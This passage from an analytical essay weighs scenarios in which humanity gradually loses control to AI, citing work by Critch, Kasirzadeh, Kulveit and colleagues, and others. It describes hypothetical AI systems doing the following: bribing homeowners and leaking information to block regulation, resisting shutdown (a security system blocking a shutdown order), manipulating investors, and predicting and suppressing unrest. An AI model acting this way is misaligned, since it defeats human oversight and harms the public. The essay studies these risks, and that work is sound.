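Critch's faster stories involve more look-ahead. The slow versions need software that finds profitable decisions for one company at a time. In a fast version that takes about two years, automated organisations leak information through anonymous news sites to strengthen their bargaining position, and homeowners receive free cars and houses to discourage them from supporting regulation. This behaviour is much harder to explain without systems that predict how people will respond. A rapid loss of control may therefore need planning that a slow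 one does not.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a process with even less direction. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She draws on systems analysis, which studies how disturbances spread through connected parts, as when one failed power station overloads others. In her scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass unemployment, manipulation, insecure devices and surveillance make each other worse.

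Nothing in this scenario pushes towards AI control, and the accumulated damage may not leave any AI system in charge. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts Kasirzadeh's collapse and the displacement of human workers under one heading, "gradual loss of control", and classifies it as unintentional. But the two differ in a way that matters here. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people lose the power to steer their future when society collapses, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account they may lose that power while the economy thrives.

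### Who predicts what

Gradual delegation avoids most of the obstacles that the necessity argument relies on. Customers and shareholders reward each step as it happens. If one company's attempt to automate a job fails, another can try the next year.

Working sequences may not be rare either. If companies and governments could automate 12 functions of society in any order, there would be about 479 million possible orders. On Critch's account, all of them would end with people losing control, whereas only one sequence worked in the earlier 12-step example, so nobody would need to search for one that works. This assumes that people don't keep control of a function that would let them halt the rest.

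Directors still forecast sales, officials forecast budgets, and AI systems may forecast both at almost every step, but none of them has to forecast that people will lose control. Some of the AI systems may not forecast anything, because systems that act on learned habits or stored values can also survive competition. The claim that something must predict the outcome is therefore false in this scenario, and so are the narrower claims that the AI must predict it or must simulate it inside its network.

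This does not mean that AI systems incapable of planning could disempower humanity. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI can compete with people in almost every role, including management and military strategy. Many of these jobs require planning, so the world they describe would probably contain many AI planners, even though none of them would be planning to disempower humanity. Restricting AI systems that plan over long periods might therefore slow this process by leaving more jobs to people. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues proposed such restrictions, though to address a different danger.

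The result would be disempowerment without any attempt at takeover, and Kulveit and colleagues present their scenario as an alternative to a sudden takeover.

### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios described by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. According to Jedlička, both accounts include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back, so the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička also criticises a mathematical model in which AI improves itself without limit, because it assumes that nothing except limited resources will interfere.

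Expectations alone can change what happens. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks the expected arrival of very advanced AI could likewise set off political movements and serious conflict before the technology exists, and calls such a break a "social singularity". The result might be a reversal or some other disruption that the gradual scenarios don't include.

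Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition, including regulation, redistribution and protest, and explain why each might fail. But they say little about how strong organised resistance might be, and such resistance has changed how people used a technology many times. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end.

However, people might see little to resist. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete, so workers would do well for much of the transition. Christiano similarly expects that there may never be a moment when people generally agree that things have gone wrong. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about armed forces,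 where human control might shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded their authority.

Noticing the loss of control would also not be enough to stop it. The directors of the food companies could know exactly where the industry was heading and still be unable to accept a 1% profit while their rivals earned more. Critch describes the same problem among countries, where those with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. People have sometimes solved such problems by agreement, but it is unclear whether enough countries could agree while AI was still making them richer.

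### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

If AI systems did what people wanted, they might warn of the danger or avoid causing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, that aligned AI could make better decisions and even increase people's effective control over their situation, and that refusing to delegate could therefore be a serious mistake.

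Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. In the food example, each company's ordering software did what the company asked, and the trouble came from what the companies wanted and from the competition between them. An aligned system could have warned a director that the industry was becoming dangerously dependent, but the director would still have had to choose between ignoring the warning and losing customers. A warning to the government would have been more useful, if the government wanted to hear it and could still act.

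This reply depends on whether the AI obeys one company or advises all ten on an agreement that would leave each of them better off. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and tools that help people bargain collectively. If such systems worked well, aligned AI would make the coordination problem easier to solve.

A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claims that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or change its task, so in the last stage of the food example, the minister could instruct the software to serve remote towns. Corrigibility would help less if people no longer understood the system well enough to know what to correct.

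Another objection is that people would still own the AI. Rob Wiblin pointed out in an interview that the owners would then receive the profits, so people would not lose income. In reply, Kulveit and colleagues compare such owners to the English landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs as the economy grew. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in very profitable companies but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they are having an effect. Ownership would probably protect people's incomes for longer than it protected their influence, and it would protect only those who owned something.

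### Whether people could take control back

Even a severe loss of influence might be temporary. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, permanent disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way of getting it back. The paper uses a scale of influence from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (a great deal). A low score describes people's influence at one time and doesn't show that they can't recover it.

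Most of the mechanisms in the gradual accounts concern the first condition. In the food example, returning to human planning would take three years and cause shortages, but a determined government could build up stocks, train planners and withdraw in stages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also discusses whether people could respond to such problems as they emerge, and contrasts them with AI takeovers and coups, where it may be too late to respond by the time the risk is apparent.

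The loss of control becomes permanent only if something prevents people from taking control back. Withdrawing the AI systems might kill so many people that no government would attempt it. Or some people might defend the systems. In one of Critch's stories, governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Finally, the AI systems themselves might resist.

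If AI systems resisted, people would now be the ones who needed to look ahead, because regaining control would take a long, unrehearsed series of steps against opponents who could stop them. The AI systems would only need to keep things as they were, and could do some of that by habit. For instance, a security system trained to block unusual commands might block an order to shut it down. But people would keep trying new methods, and would eventually find one that these habits didn't cover. The AI systems would then need either to predict what people would do next or to rely on human allies who could.

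Kulveit and colleagues' account depends more on prediction near its end. They suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. Officials might have installed these forecasting systems simply to reduce crime, so the AI would predict what people will do without aiming to disempower them. A gradual loss of control can plausibly begin without an AI that foresees where it leads, but it's less clear that it could become permanent if the AI systems couldn't look ahead at all.

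Researchers disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Critch estimated in 2024 that there was an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. That is his personal judgement, and the accounts of gradual loss of control contain no data for deriving such a figure.

### How to measure the drift

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking how much popular content people still create themselves, and how complex legislation becomes, as a rough sign of whether people can follow it. Counting the companies that use AI would reveal much less about delegation, because a company that uses AI to draft emails would count the same as one that lets it choose suppliers.

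Labour's share of GDP has been measured for a long time, and its stability suggests that the economic part of the process had hardly begun when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025. Wages might give little warning of the rest of the process, because in the simplified model they keep rising until shortly before automation is complete.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend similar measures for narrower fields, including research. AI research may be the most important of these, because it produces the next generation of AI systems. If researchers delegated so much of this work to AI that they could no longer judge it, they would also find it harder to check those systems.

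*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people use language models. It doesn't treat deferring to an AI as disempowering in itself, and describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive than what can happen in a single conversation. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams won business while producing work that reflected human values less well, gradual disempowerment could begin while people still had their jobs.

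None of these measures would show a loss of control by itself, because control is lost only if people cannot stop relying on the AI systems without unacceptable disruption. A company or ministry could estimate that disruption by turning off its AI systems for a week and recording which work stopped and who still knew how to do it.
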